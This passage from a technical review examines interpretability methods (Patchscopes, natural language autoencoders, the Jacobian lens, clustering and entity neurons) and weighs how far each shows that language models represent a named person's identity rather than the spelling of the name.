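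Several older methods fit this definition. Causal tracing is a Patchscope whose target prompt is the source prompt with noise added. The "logit lens", which turns an intermediate state directly into scores for the next token, is a Patchscope that copies the state into the final layer, so no later layers process it. A description takes more computation, because the model has to run many layers for many tokens to write one.

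The copied state is the target run's only link to the source prompt, so anything in the description that depends on that prompt must have come through this one vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the later layers can also add information. A successful reading therefore shows that a fact can be decoded from the state with the help of those layers, but doesn't show that the state already contained it.

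### From "Wales" to Diana

To see how the representation of a name develops, they read the state at its last token after each of the first ten layers, always copying it into the same layer of the target run. For "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer chat model built on LLaMA, layers 1 and 2 gave "Country in the United Kingdom" and layer 3 gave "Country in Europe". Both describe Wales. The output described a title held by queens at layer 4 and the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales at layer 5. It did not name Diana or describe her as an individual until layer 6.

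"Alexander the Great" took a stranger route in Pythia 12B. At layer 1 the model continued "Great" into "Great Britain". Layers 2 to 4 led to Wall Street and the crash of 1929, apparently by way of the Great Depression. The ancient ruler appeared at layer 5. Other people show the same progression:

| Name | Model | Earliest readings | First reading that fits the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Smith | Vicuna 13B | The Smithsonian (layer 1), a rock band (layer 2) | Actor and rapper (layer 3) |
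| Will Smith | Pythia 12B | Smith & Wesson (layer 1) | American actor (layer 2) |
| Queen Victoria | Vicuna 13B | Victoria's Secret (layers 1–2) | Queen of the United Kingdom (layer 3) |
| Paris Hilton | Vicuna 13B | A type of pasta (layer 1), Hilton hotels (layers 2–4) | Socialite and television personality (layer 5) |
| Dwayne Johnson | Vicuna 13B | Johnson & Johnson (layers 1–2) | Actor and wrestler (layer 3) |
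| George Washington | Pythia 12B | The US capital (layers 1–2) | American president (layer 3) |

The pasta comes from "ton", the last token of "Hilton", which the model extended to "tony" (presumably as in rigatoni). In many of the earliest readings, the model similarly treats the final token as the start of a longer string and completes it, as the literal-token account would predict for these layers. Once the reading fits the person, the output normally begins with the colon instead, so the model is treating "x" as a complete name. By then the earlier tokens must have affected the state, because only they distinguish Will Smith from the Smithsonian.

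This supports a fused name, but several of the later readings are too vague to identify anyone. "American actor" fits thousands of people. George Washington was an "American president" at layer 3 and an "American revolutionary" from layers 4 to 6, and his name didn't appear until layer 8. We would expect readings like these under the attribute-bundle variant, but they could also come from following the worked examples, since the one for DiCaprio is just as vague.

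Dwayne Johnson's description included "The Rock", a name that the source prompt never used. A model that has recovered the string "Dwayne Johnson" could supply his nickname from memory, just as it supplies his profession, so the nickname doesn't show that the hidden state represents the man apart from the spelling of his name.

### Popular and rare entities, and why the readings get worse

For a larger test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of questions about people, films, places and other things. They compared each generated description with the short description on Wikipedia using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Vicuna, similarity rose over about the first five layers and then slowly fell. The least popular subjects scored much lower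 than the most popular ones throughout.

The score is a poor measure of identity. If Wikipedia's description is "American actor", then the output "American actor" gets the top score whichever American actor the state represents. The rise over five layers shows that the state increasingly produces descriptions of the right kind of entity. The attribute-bundle variant and the identity account predict this equally well.

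Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the fall after layer 5 comes from the placeholder, not from the model losing track of the entity. The patch replaces the state at "x" only from the target layer onwards. Below that layer the state is still that of an ordinary letter x, and the tokens the model writes afterwards can attend to it there. The later the patch, the more layers of the original "x" they can attend to. The outputs support this explanation, since from layer 7 on the reading for Paris Hilton changed from a socialite to "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and by layer 10 it was "x is a placeholder".

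Because this test always used the same source and target layer, it can't show whether a worse result comes from the state itself or from the layer it was copied into. Another of their experiments can, because it varied the two layers independently. It tested GPT-J on one attribute at a time. For example, the target prompt might be "The largest city in x", with x's state replaced by the state at "States" from a sentence that mentioned the United States. They used only facts that GPT-J could already complete, 1,453 items in 12 tasks, and compared the results with a probe trained on the same states. A reading counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one target layer.

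The Patchscope needed no training, yet it did significantly better than the probe on six tasks and significantly worse on one. On the two tasks about people where both were tested, it scored lower than the probe, averaging 46.3% across source layers against 53.8% for an athlete's sport, and 72.2% against 75.9% for an athlete's position. It also named a person's father correctly 25.3% of the time, a task with too few examples to train a probe. Of the three tasks, this one depends most on which person is meant, since a description such as "American actor" would not be enough to work out who someone's father was.

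Readings worked best when both layers were early or in the middle. Late target layers did worse, as the placeholder explanation predicts. Late source layers also did worse, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain differently. They say that because the model is trained to predict the next token, the state shifts towards that prediction in later layers and the attribute becomes harder to extract. They cite earlier work with linear maps that found no such decline when the next token was the attribute itself. If this explanation is right, a poor reading from a late layer is weak evidence that the state no longer represents the person.

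### Looking the person up while writing

The bigger difficulty is that even an accurate description doesn't show that the patched state represented Diana's identity. The state went into layer 6 of the target run, which left 34 of Vicuna's 40 layers to process it. As in causal tracing, those layers could have looked her up from a state that recorded only the tokens "Diana, Princess of Wales", and produced the same description. The literal-token, name-unit and identity accounts all predict this output, so layer 6 is where the state first contains enough information to find Diana, but it may not be where the state first represents her. Patching into a later layer would leave fewer layers for such a lookup, but it would also let the placeholder affect the output more.

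One Patchscopes result shows directly that the reading model contributes to the description. When Vicuna 13B read states from the smaller Vicuna 7B, the descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia than when the 7B model read its own states, for both popular and rare entities. The states came from the 7B model in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the reader. This is useful for producing expressive descriptions, but it makes it harder to tell what the small model's state represents, because some of the description may come from the reader.

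How much could a reader do with no state at all? Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving the reading model the source text and the question but no hidden state. They compared it with Patchscopes and with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the reader to answer questions about the states at every token of the source. They also trained models to reconstruct the source text from a single state, and then had a reader answer from the reconstruction. These are the results for athletes in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over source layers 1 to 15 for the Patchscopes and LIT rows:

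| What the reader used | Correct sport | Correct position |
|---|---|---|
| The source text, with no state | 76% | 59% |
| One hidden state (Patchscopes) | 73% | 41% |
| The states at every token (LIT) | 84% | 66% |
| Text reconstructed from one state by a second copy of Llama | 47% | 26% |

Patchscopes did no better than the plain text, even though it got credit if the answer appeared for any target layer and there are few possible sports. With a single pair of layers (15 into 1), its accuracy was 22% for sport and 11% for position. LIT beat the plain text on athletes in Llama, but that may reflect its extra training in answering questions, and both scored 64% across all six kinds of fact. In a second model, Ministral 8B, LIT was slightly ahead on position and behind on sport.

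Li and colleagues establish that a correct answer can't be evidence that the hidden state represents the athlete when the name alone is enough to produce that answer. These results don't show that the state lacks such a representation. A model that works from the text has hidden states too, and may form a representation of the athlete as it reads the name.

The last row of the table comes closest to testing the lookup explanation. For three of the six kinds of fact, none of them about people, answering from reconstructed text worked about as well as Patchscopes. For athletes, it reached roughly two thirds of the Patchscopes accuracy. The gap could mean that the state holds information about the athlete beyond the name. But the reconstruction models learned from general web passages and may be bad at names, and Patchscopes had the advantage of many target layers, so the gap is weak evidence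 either way.

Li and colleagues also set up cases where the reader had learned facts that the source model had not. The reader often answered from its own training, so its description of a person can contain facts that the source model never learned.

### Purple broccoli

The model reading a hidden state can also override information in the source prompt. In *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the source prompt contains "Here is a purple broccoli", and the target prompt is a question about whether x is green or purple. When the hidden state for "broccoli" replaces x, the model answers "green".

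Gong and colleagues built a set of such cases in which the model clearly preferred one colour before seeing any context, and a comparison set in which it had no preference. The source always gave the less common of two colours, and they asked each question with the options in both orders. In four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the preference made the reading match the source 18.84% less often on average (range 11.84% to 28.47%). Their wider dataset includes people's names paired with pronouns, countries or religions, but this comparison used only colours.

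They attribute the error to the reader's bias toward words that often occur together in training text, which is probably part of the explanation. But the state for "broccoli" may already contain "green" alongside the "purple" that attention brought in, if early layers add associated facts to a state, as Geva and colleagues found for named subjects. A reader that output the stronger of the two would then be describing the state accurately. The comparison between the two sets doesn't separate these explanations, because a strong association would affect both the state and the reader.

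Their correction, called BALOR, runs the question a second time with the actual word in place of the patched "x". This shows what the model would say from the word alone. The method then adjusts the score of each possible next token:

corrected score = (1 + α) × (score with the patched state) − α × (score with the plain word)

Here α sets the strength of the correction. As an invented example, suppose green scores 5 and purple 4 in the patched run, while green scores 6 and purple 2 with the plain word. With α = 1, green's corrected score is 10 − 6 = 4 and purple's is 8 − 2 = 6, so the answer changes from green to purple. Gong and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 33% over existing methods.

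The same bias should matter for namesakes. A state for "Michael Jordan" taken from a text about machine learning might well be read as the basketball player, even if the state encoded the context. BALOR could help there, since it brings out what the context added. It would not help with Diana, whose source prompt contained only her name, because it subtracts whatever the name alone would lead the model to say, including both what comes from a spelling lookup and what comes from any real representation of her.

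### Natural language autoencoders

Patchscopes has no built-in check on whether a description is true to the state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added one by translating the description back. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state into a few short passages of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only this text and has to produce the original vector. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained the two together to make the rebuilt vector match, and scored them by

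fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt vector) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average vector)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. Training from scratch produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

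The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about particulars, which limits their use for identifying a person. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may wrongly describe it as mentioning a specific king of that dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check such claims against the source text. The text supported general claims about the topic more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

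A description that names the right dynasty but the wrong king resembles the case in which a model turned Roberto Mancini into another figure from Italian football. The state may hold a person's attributes without identifying the individual, but the scoring offers a simpler explanation. Two kings of one dynasty probably have similar vectors, so naming the wrong one would add little to the error, and training would do little to correct it. The descriptions leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained, and whatever distinguishes the two kings could easily be in that part.

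Reconstruction helps a little in telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the rebuilt vector more than deleting a false one did, although individual cases were noisy. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so a person's name that appears at only one token deserves less trust than one that recurs in the descriptions of nearby ones.

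The lookup problem remains because the verbalizer is a full language model, and the researchers acknowledge that it might infer things the state doesn't contain. It also sometimes quotes the source text word for word, so some spelling evidently reaches it. A good reconstruction score doesn't rule out either problem, because a description that only repeats the name would help rebuild a state that records the name.

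The method adds a way to change a state by editing text. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with the related words, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. An experimenter could similarly replace one of a person's names with another in a description and measure how far the rebuilt vector moves. The experiments with Claude do not include this comparison.

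### The Jacobian lens

Another tool from Anthropic avoids using a language model as the reader. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a hidden state disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. To build it, the researchers nudge a state at layer *l* mathematically and work out how the final-layer states at that position and all later ones would shift. For small nudges the relationship is linear, so a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) describes it. They average this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

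*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

The Jacobian lens multiplies a state by *J*(*l*) and applies the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same without the matrix, treating states as if they had the same meaning at every layer. Because the Jacobian lens applies one fixed matrix per layer, it can't identify a particular name and then retrieve the person it refers to, as a Patchscope's remaining layers can.

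The lens can find a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the answer for the substituted concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

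The identity account requires one representation that serves many questions, and a further experiment comes closer to showing one. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the same way whether the prompt asked about the capital, the language or the continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The main experiments include no equivalent test for named people.

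This lens is poorly suited to people's names because it has one direction per vocabulary token, and most full names take several tokens. The paper describes extensions to longer phrases, but the basic lens could show only "Twain", not "Mark Twain". Its output is also nearly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Vicuna and Pythia needed only two to six of about 40 layers to get from a surname to the person. If Claude models work similarly, the lens would miss the stage at which the model identifies the person and show only what follows.

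The lens could still be useful for aliases. Suppose a text mentions only "Samuel Clemens", and "Twain" is a single token in the model's vocabulary. If the lens ranked "Twain" highly at "Clemens", the ranking could not come from the spelling of the input. It might still reflect mere association, because texts about Clemens tend to mention Twain before long and the lens picks up words that the model is likely to say later. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to swap the "Twain" component for another writer's and check whether the model's answers about Clemens change to match.

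## One person with several names, and several people with one name

Researchers can also look for identity by comparing hidden states with each other, rather than describing them one at a time with a Patchscope or an autoencoder. If the states represent people, those for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" should lie close together, and those for two men called Michael Jordan should lie apart. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured both in five models. They used ZELDA, a collection of texts in which every mention has a label for the thing it refers to. They kept entities with at least five mentions, which left 7,877 entities in about 164,500 English sentences.

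### Purity and inverse purity

Sakata and colleagues took the state at the last token of each mention and averaged all the states of an entity to find its centre. They then assigned every state to the nearest centre. The states nearest to an entity's centre make up its cluster, whether or not they belong to that entity. Each entity gets two scores:

purity = (states of the most common entity in the cluster) / (all states in the cluster)

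inverse purity = (the entity's states that fall in its own cluster) / (all of the entity's states)

Purity falls when the cluster includes other entities' states, and inverse purity falls when some of the entity's own states are outside the cluster. The F1 score combines them as 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity), and a perfect score is 1.

An invented example has ten mentions of Mark Twain, seven as "Mark Twain" and three as "Samuel Clemens", and ten mentions of his brother Orion Clemens. In this example, the model's states for the three "Samuel Clemens" mentions lie nearer to Orion's centre than to Twain's because both brothers' names end in "Clemens".

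| Entity | States in its cluster | Purity | Inverse purity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Twain | 7, all his own | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Orion Clemens | 13, of which 10 are his own | 10/13 = 0.77 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 0.87 |

Twain's F1 is still 0.82, even though every "Samuel Clemens" state was grouped with his brother. The most frequent name dominates both an entity's centre and its score, so a high F1 doesn't show that the rarer names lie near that centre.

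### Scoring how difficult a name is

Many names are easy to assign, so Sakata and colleagues also scored how ambiguous each mention is and how much each entity's names vary. They measured ambiguity as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log *p*(*i*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of a mention's uses that refer to entity *i*. In their data, "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives an entropy of 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, which gives an entropy of 1.20. They excluded mentions with only one meaning from the ambiguity test.

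For variability, they took the average difference in spelling over all pairs of an entity's names:

*D* = average of *L*(*a*, *b*) / (length of the longer name)

*L* is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns name *a* into name *b*. Turning "Samuel Clemens" into "Mark Twain" takes 11 edits, and dividing by the 14 characters in the longer name gives a score of 0.79. The score for "Obama" and "Barack Obama" is 7/12, or 0.58.

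The Obama figure points to a problem with using this measure for people. Dropping a first name counts as a large change in spelling, but the state comes from the last token of the mention, which is normally the same for "Obama" and "Barack Obama". A middling variability score for a person may therefore reflect surnames used alone rather than true aliases.

### The scores of five models

Sakata and colleagues compared the models with three baselines that ignore the surrounding sentence. The first gives every occurrence of a name a new random vector. The second gives each distinct name one random vector, so "Obama" has the same vector wherever it appears. The third uses FastText, a set of fixed word vectors, averaged over the mention's tokens. The second and third baselines can't distinguish Barack from Michelle Obama when both are called only "Obama". FastText vectors reflect more than spelling,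 though, because they were learned from the words that surround each word in text, so related names may have similar vectors.

The table gives the area under the curve of F1 against difficulty, which is roughly the average F1 with each difficulty level weighted equally. For the language models, it gives the score from the best layer.

| Source of the vectors | Ambiguous mentions | Variable names |
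|---|---|---|
| New random vector for each occurrence | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One random vector for each name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |

All five models beat the baselines on both tests, but the margins differ a lot. On ambiguous mentions, even vectors that contain no information score 0.67. Sakata and colleagues call this success coincidental. Each ambiguous mention has only about two candidate entities, and each state shifts its own entity's centre slightly towards itself, so even a random vector often lands in the right cluster. The fair comparison for the models' scores of 0.80 to 0.89 is therefore 0.67 rather than zero.

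The results for variable names are stronger. Giving each name its own random vector scored 0.41, roughly what we would expect from a model that stored each name as a separate unit and nothing else. The four larger models scored about twice that. GPT-2, at 0.66, was only slightly ahead of FastText.

All the models did markedly worse on entities with a variability above 0.8, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés". Llama-2 7B's F1 on such entities was about 0.5. Twain and Clemens, at 0.79, would fall just below this range. The identity and name-unit accounts differ most on entities above 0.8, because their names share almost nothing that could make the model's states for them similar. But the drop doesn't refute the identity account, since a model may never have learned that a team's old and current names refer to the same team.

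### The early peak and the late decline

The scores for Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, change with depth as follows:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous mentions | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Variable names | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

At layer 0, the state is only the starting vector of the last token. On ambiguous mentions it scores the same as one random vector per name, as expected. GPT-2 starts higher, at 0.54, probably because it also adds a vector for the token's position in the text. This makes repeated uses of a name differ, which raises the score even though the differences are unrelated to who is meant.

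In Llama-2 7B, the states for one entity's different names have largely converged by layer 8. They then diverge again in later layers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if identity emerged there. The other three large models show a similar decline in convergence. The score for ambiguous mentions dips slightly and recovers, so Llama-2 7B continues to separate Georgia the country from Georgia the US state through the final layers.

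Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with the grouping by entity, which is similar to how Ghandeharioun and colleagues explained poor readings from late layers. The design of Sakata and colleagues' experiment may have strengthened this interference. The models read each sentence twice, and the scored state came from the second copy, where a model can predict the next word by copying it from the first. The late-layer state at a name may therefore mostly encode the word that follows the name in that sentence.

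Another study also found the best grouping in early layers, but the grouping worsened in the middle layers and then improved again. In *IRIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) matched entries that describe the same thing in two databases by directly comparing their hidden states. In one pair of databases, states from layers 1 to 4 of Llama 3.1 8B put the correct match first for 97.9% of entries. This fell to 74.6% for layers 12 to 14, then rose to 85.6% for layers 24 to 26 and 96.5% for the last three layers. The early layers may have done well partly because they retained matching words from the prompts, which included each entry's type, its relations and a full English name that the model had generated.

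### Three choices that affect the conclusion

Giving the model a sentence twice lets its state at the second mention of a name reflect clarifying words that follow the name, because the second mention can attend to everything in the first copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method and tested it on sentences that begin identically and end differently. In the second copy, the states for the shared beginning reflected the different endings.

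For namesakes, this makes the test fairer, but it also lets the sentence's topic affect the state. Texts about a basketball player and texts about a computer scientist contain different words, and a state could land in the right cluster just by absorbing some of them. The scores by layer make this a serious possibility. On ambiguous mentions, Llama-2 7B goes from 0.38 to 0.81 in a single layer, which is enough for attention to mix in surrounding words but seems very little for working out who is meant. Topic could also bring aliases together. If a text says "Samuel Clemens, better known as Mark Twain" and then mentions "Clemens" again, the second "Clemens" can even attend to "Twain". A useful control would score the state at another word in the same sentence, such as the verb. If verbs also clustered by entity, much of the result would be due to topic.

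**Fitting the projection with entity labels.** Distances behave oddly when vectors have thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors reached an F1 of 0.99 over the whole dataset, but in 20 dimensions they scored 0.01. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the models' states to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions with a high ratio of

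(spread between the centres of different entities) / (spread within each entity's own states)

LDA requires each state to be labeled with its entity. If "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" differ strongly along some direction, that direction adds to the spread within one entity, so LDA tends to discard it. LDA therefore removes many of the traces of spelling that the experiment is meant to look for. The result shows that an entity's names lie close together along a small set of directions in the full state, but the full states could still differ a great deal.

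That makes the clustering score more like the result of a trained probe than a direct measurement of the model's state, and the same cautions apply. Sakata and colleagues held out a fifth of the data when they trained a separate linear probe, which reached an F1 of about 0.9, but they describe no such split for LDA. After the same reduction to 20 dimensions, FastText scored 0.85 over the whole dataset against 0.91 for Llama-2 7B. With the help of the labels, then, fixed word vectors that don't depend on the sentence were enough for most mentions.

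The results combine people with places and teams and don't give separate scores for people. A model can separate Oxford the city from Oxford the university because they are different kinds of thing, without representing either one individually. Two footballers with the same name would be a harder test, and the attribute-bundle variant and the identity account differ on it. Aliases also vary by type of entity. Several names for a rugby team share "Maori", whereas a pen name may share nothing with the name it replaces. If the data include Barack Obama but not Michelle Obama, the score can't reveal that a model confuses the two, a limitation that Sakata and colleagues acknowledge.

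### People's aliases in two scripts

In a later study, *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) used only people and compared their probe with a classifier given only spelling. Their dataset had 601 people, each with a main name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Both names were written in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They gave a model two names and asked whether these belonged to the same person. In nearly all the non-matching pairs, the two people had the same occupation, so knowing the occupation alone would not help.

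A linear probe trained on hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B from Latin-script name pairs was tested on Devanagari pairs. At the question mark, after both names, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) was 0.925 with Marathi prompts. A classifier that used only five measures of how alike the two written names were, such as their shared characters and whether their last tokens agreed, did just as well, at 0.933, so the probe's accuracy alone is not good evidence that the model represents identity across scripts.

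Gopal and colleagues then rebuilt the non-matching pairs so that their names were about as similar as those in the matching pairs. The spelling classifier dropped to 0.796, while the probe still reached 0.908. The states therefore contain useful information beyond those five measures. That information might be identity, but it could also be subtler spelling cues or how familiar each name is. The researchers could also find a close match in similarity for only 144 of the 601 people. Finally, the probe read a state that comes after both names, where the model may already have compared them, so it could succeed even if neither name's own state represented the person.

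The clustering study has no control of this kind. It compares the models with fixed vectors, which do worse, but not with a classifier that groups the same mentions using both their spelling and the surrounding words.

### Readable but unused

Even if the states for Mark Twain's names clustered perfectly, the model might not use the directions in which they agree. Sakata and colleagues tried in two ways to connect clustering with the model's output. In one, they gave Llama-2 7B prompts such as "[X] was founded in", using each name of 40 organisations. When an organisation's names were similar, the most common answer made up 71% of the answers on average, compared with 39% when the names were very different. This is what we would expect if scattered states led to inconsistent answers, but unusual names are often rare, and the model may know fewer facts under them.

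In the other test, they used a Patchscope with Llama-2 13B. For example, they copied the state for a mention of San Diego into "X" in a question about whether X refers to San Diego or San Francisco. The wrong option was always the entity with the closest state. With states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. How well an entity's states clustered correlated only weakly, at about 0.18, with how often the model chose correctly. The correct option is often the same string as the mention, so the model could choose correctly even if the state recorded only the written name.

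Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments on invented characters show much more clearly that a probe can read a property the model doesn't use. Their probe could read Alice's trait at the tokens of Bob, who was described after her, but the model didn't use that copy to answer plain questions. They trained the probe on 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters and implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, for each character. The traits of the current and previous characters lay in largely unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between the probe's weights for them, so the copy was separate from the model's representation of Bob himself.

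To test whether the model used the copy, they patched its states on short lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The target prompt gave Alice some other trait and asked whether anyone on the list was tall. Patching in the states at Alice's tokens from a run in which she was tall pushed the answer towards "yes". Patching in the states at Bob's tokens from the same run, at every layer, had "virtually zero impact". The result was similar when the model had to name the tall character. Patches at the tokens of the characters concerned changed the name it gave, but patches at the tokens of the characters after them did not.

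The short lists probably contained a copy, since patching the next character's tokens changed the answer when the model was asked who came after Alice. The copy also seems to matter when the model decides whether any neighbouring characters have opposite traits. Adding the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at "Bob is cool" made the model more likely to report a conflict.

Names may work similarly. The directions in which "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" agree could affect a model's answer about whether two sentences concern the same man, but not its answer about where he was born. The experiments on invented characters show that each kind of question needs its own test, though they don't show that this split occurs with famous people. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a simpler case in small models that process nested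 brackets. Probes could read three properties of the sequence, including how deeply the brackets were nested. Removing the directions for two of them, depth and distance, had almost no effect on performance. Only blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse.

A model can also give the wrong answer despite using the information. When Gopal and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B in Marathi whether two Devanagari names belonged to the same person, it answered "yes" for only 8.5% of the matching pairs, compared with 35.1% in Latin script. It nearly always rejected non-matching pairs, and its preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger for the matching ones. Adding a single constant to that preference raised balanced accuracy on the test pairs from 0.525 to 0.879. Most of what the probe could read had thus reached the output, but the model's threshold for answering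 "yes" was far too high.

Patching confirmed that states at the names affect this judgement. Gopal and colleagues took the hidden state at the second name from a run with Latin spellings and copied it into the Devanagari run. In the middle layers this moved the model clearly towards "yes", whereas patches at the first name had little effect. Patching both names and the question mark over layers 12 to 17 corrected half of the Marathi errors, though they could test only 12 pairs. The model can first compare the two names at the second one, so the patch may have carried over the conclusion that they match rather than a representation of the person. To check this, the researchers also patched in states from runs about the wrong person. The right person's state worked better in Marathi, but in Hindi and English the estimates were uncertain enough that the difference could have been zero.

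This problem is hard to avoid when comparing two names in one prompt. A cleaner test would take the state from a prompt with only one name, using aliases and namesakes as the sources, as in the patching experiment described later. Distances between whole states could also miss a small component that stays the same across a person's names. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* looks for such a component in single neurons.

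## Neurons that respond to one person under several spellings

Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons. At each token position, a neuron computes one number, its activation, from the hidden state and adds a fixed vector to the state, scaled by that number. If a neuron were active for every way of writing Barack Obama's name and for nothing else, its vector would represent him in the hidden state regardless of spelling. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, by Yona and colleagues, reports neurons that come close to this, which the researchers call entity cells. The evidence is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers.

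A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Recordings from human patients have found somewhat similar "concept cells". *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Most picture-selective cells are less general. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that only 86 of 314 also responded to the matching written name.

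### The search and the stability score

Yona and colleagues searched for one neuron for each of 200 popular entities from PopQA: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other things, mostly films and series. They gave the model short prompts such as "The age of Barack Obama" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last name token. Some neurons are active on almost any text, so they measured each activation against the same neuron's behaviour on 399 generic statements:

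*z* = (activation − average on generic statements) / (standard deviation on generic statements)

They then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

*S* = (average of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

This second formula takes the average and standard deviation over the prompts about one entity, so a neuron scores high if it responds strongly and by nearly the same amount each time. In a made-up example, a neuron with *z* values of 9 and 11 on two prompts has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. A neuron with values of 4 and 16 has the same average but a standard deviation of 6, so it scores only about 17.

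The search used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could score high by chance. A neuron with values of 5.0 and 5.2 would score 260, well above the first neuron in the example, although it responds only half as strongly.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in layers 0 to 5, and the two exceptions were the neurons for the titles "Power" and "Saw". Other models combine the tokens of a name in roughly the same layers, so the neurons in layers 0 to 5 could be part of that process.

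However, a high stability score doesn't show that a neuron represents a person rather than a word. Every prompt about Barack Obama has the same last name token, "Obama". A neuron that detects only this token would respond just as steadily as one that represents the man, and rank just as high. The search therefore only identifies candidates, and evidence about identity has to come from the tests that follow.

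### Suppressing the neuron

The first test checks whether the model loses its knowledge of an entity without the neuron. Yona and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in 20 steps from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (off) to −3. When they did this to Obama's top neuron (number 10941 in layer 2), the model lost facts about Obama, while its knowledge of Donald Trump, the control, stayed comparatively stable.

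Of the 200 entities, 131 passed an automatic filter, which required that the entity selectively lose its own facts in this way, that the neuron be in an early layer, and that the model's output not break down altogether. People passed less often than most other kinds of entity, at 26 of 48, compared with 56 of 82 places and 45 of 64 films and other things. The neurons for Mark Twain, George Washington and Muhammad Ali all failed.

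The negative factors weaken this as a test of whether the neuron is necessary. Setting a neuron to 0 removes its normal contribution. Multiplying it by −3 also adds three times the opposite of that contribution, which could disrupt the state even if the model could recall the facts without the neuron. A loss of facts at −3 therefore shows that later layers respond to this direction, but only a loss at 0 would show that they depend on the neuron.

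Trump is also an easy control because his name shares no token with Obama's. Michelle Obama would be a harder one. If the neuron represents Barack Obama, the model should still be able to say where Michelle Obama was born when the neuron is suppressed, whereas suppressing a detector for "Obama" should affect answers about both people.

The causal checks used only two questions per entity, so the filter doesn't establish that one neuron controls everything the model knows about a person. None of the neurons that Nanda and colleagues tested on facts about Michael Jordan had that much control. Qwen may organise names differently, but two questions are too few to tell.

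### Injecting the neuron where there is no name

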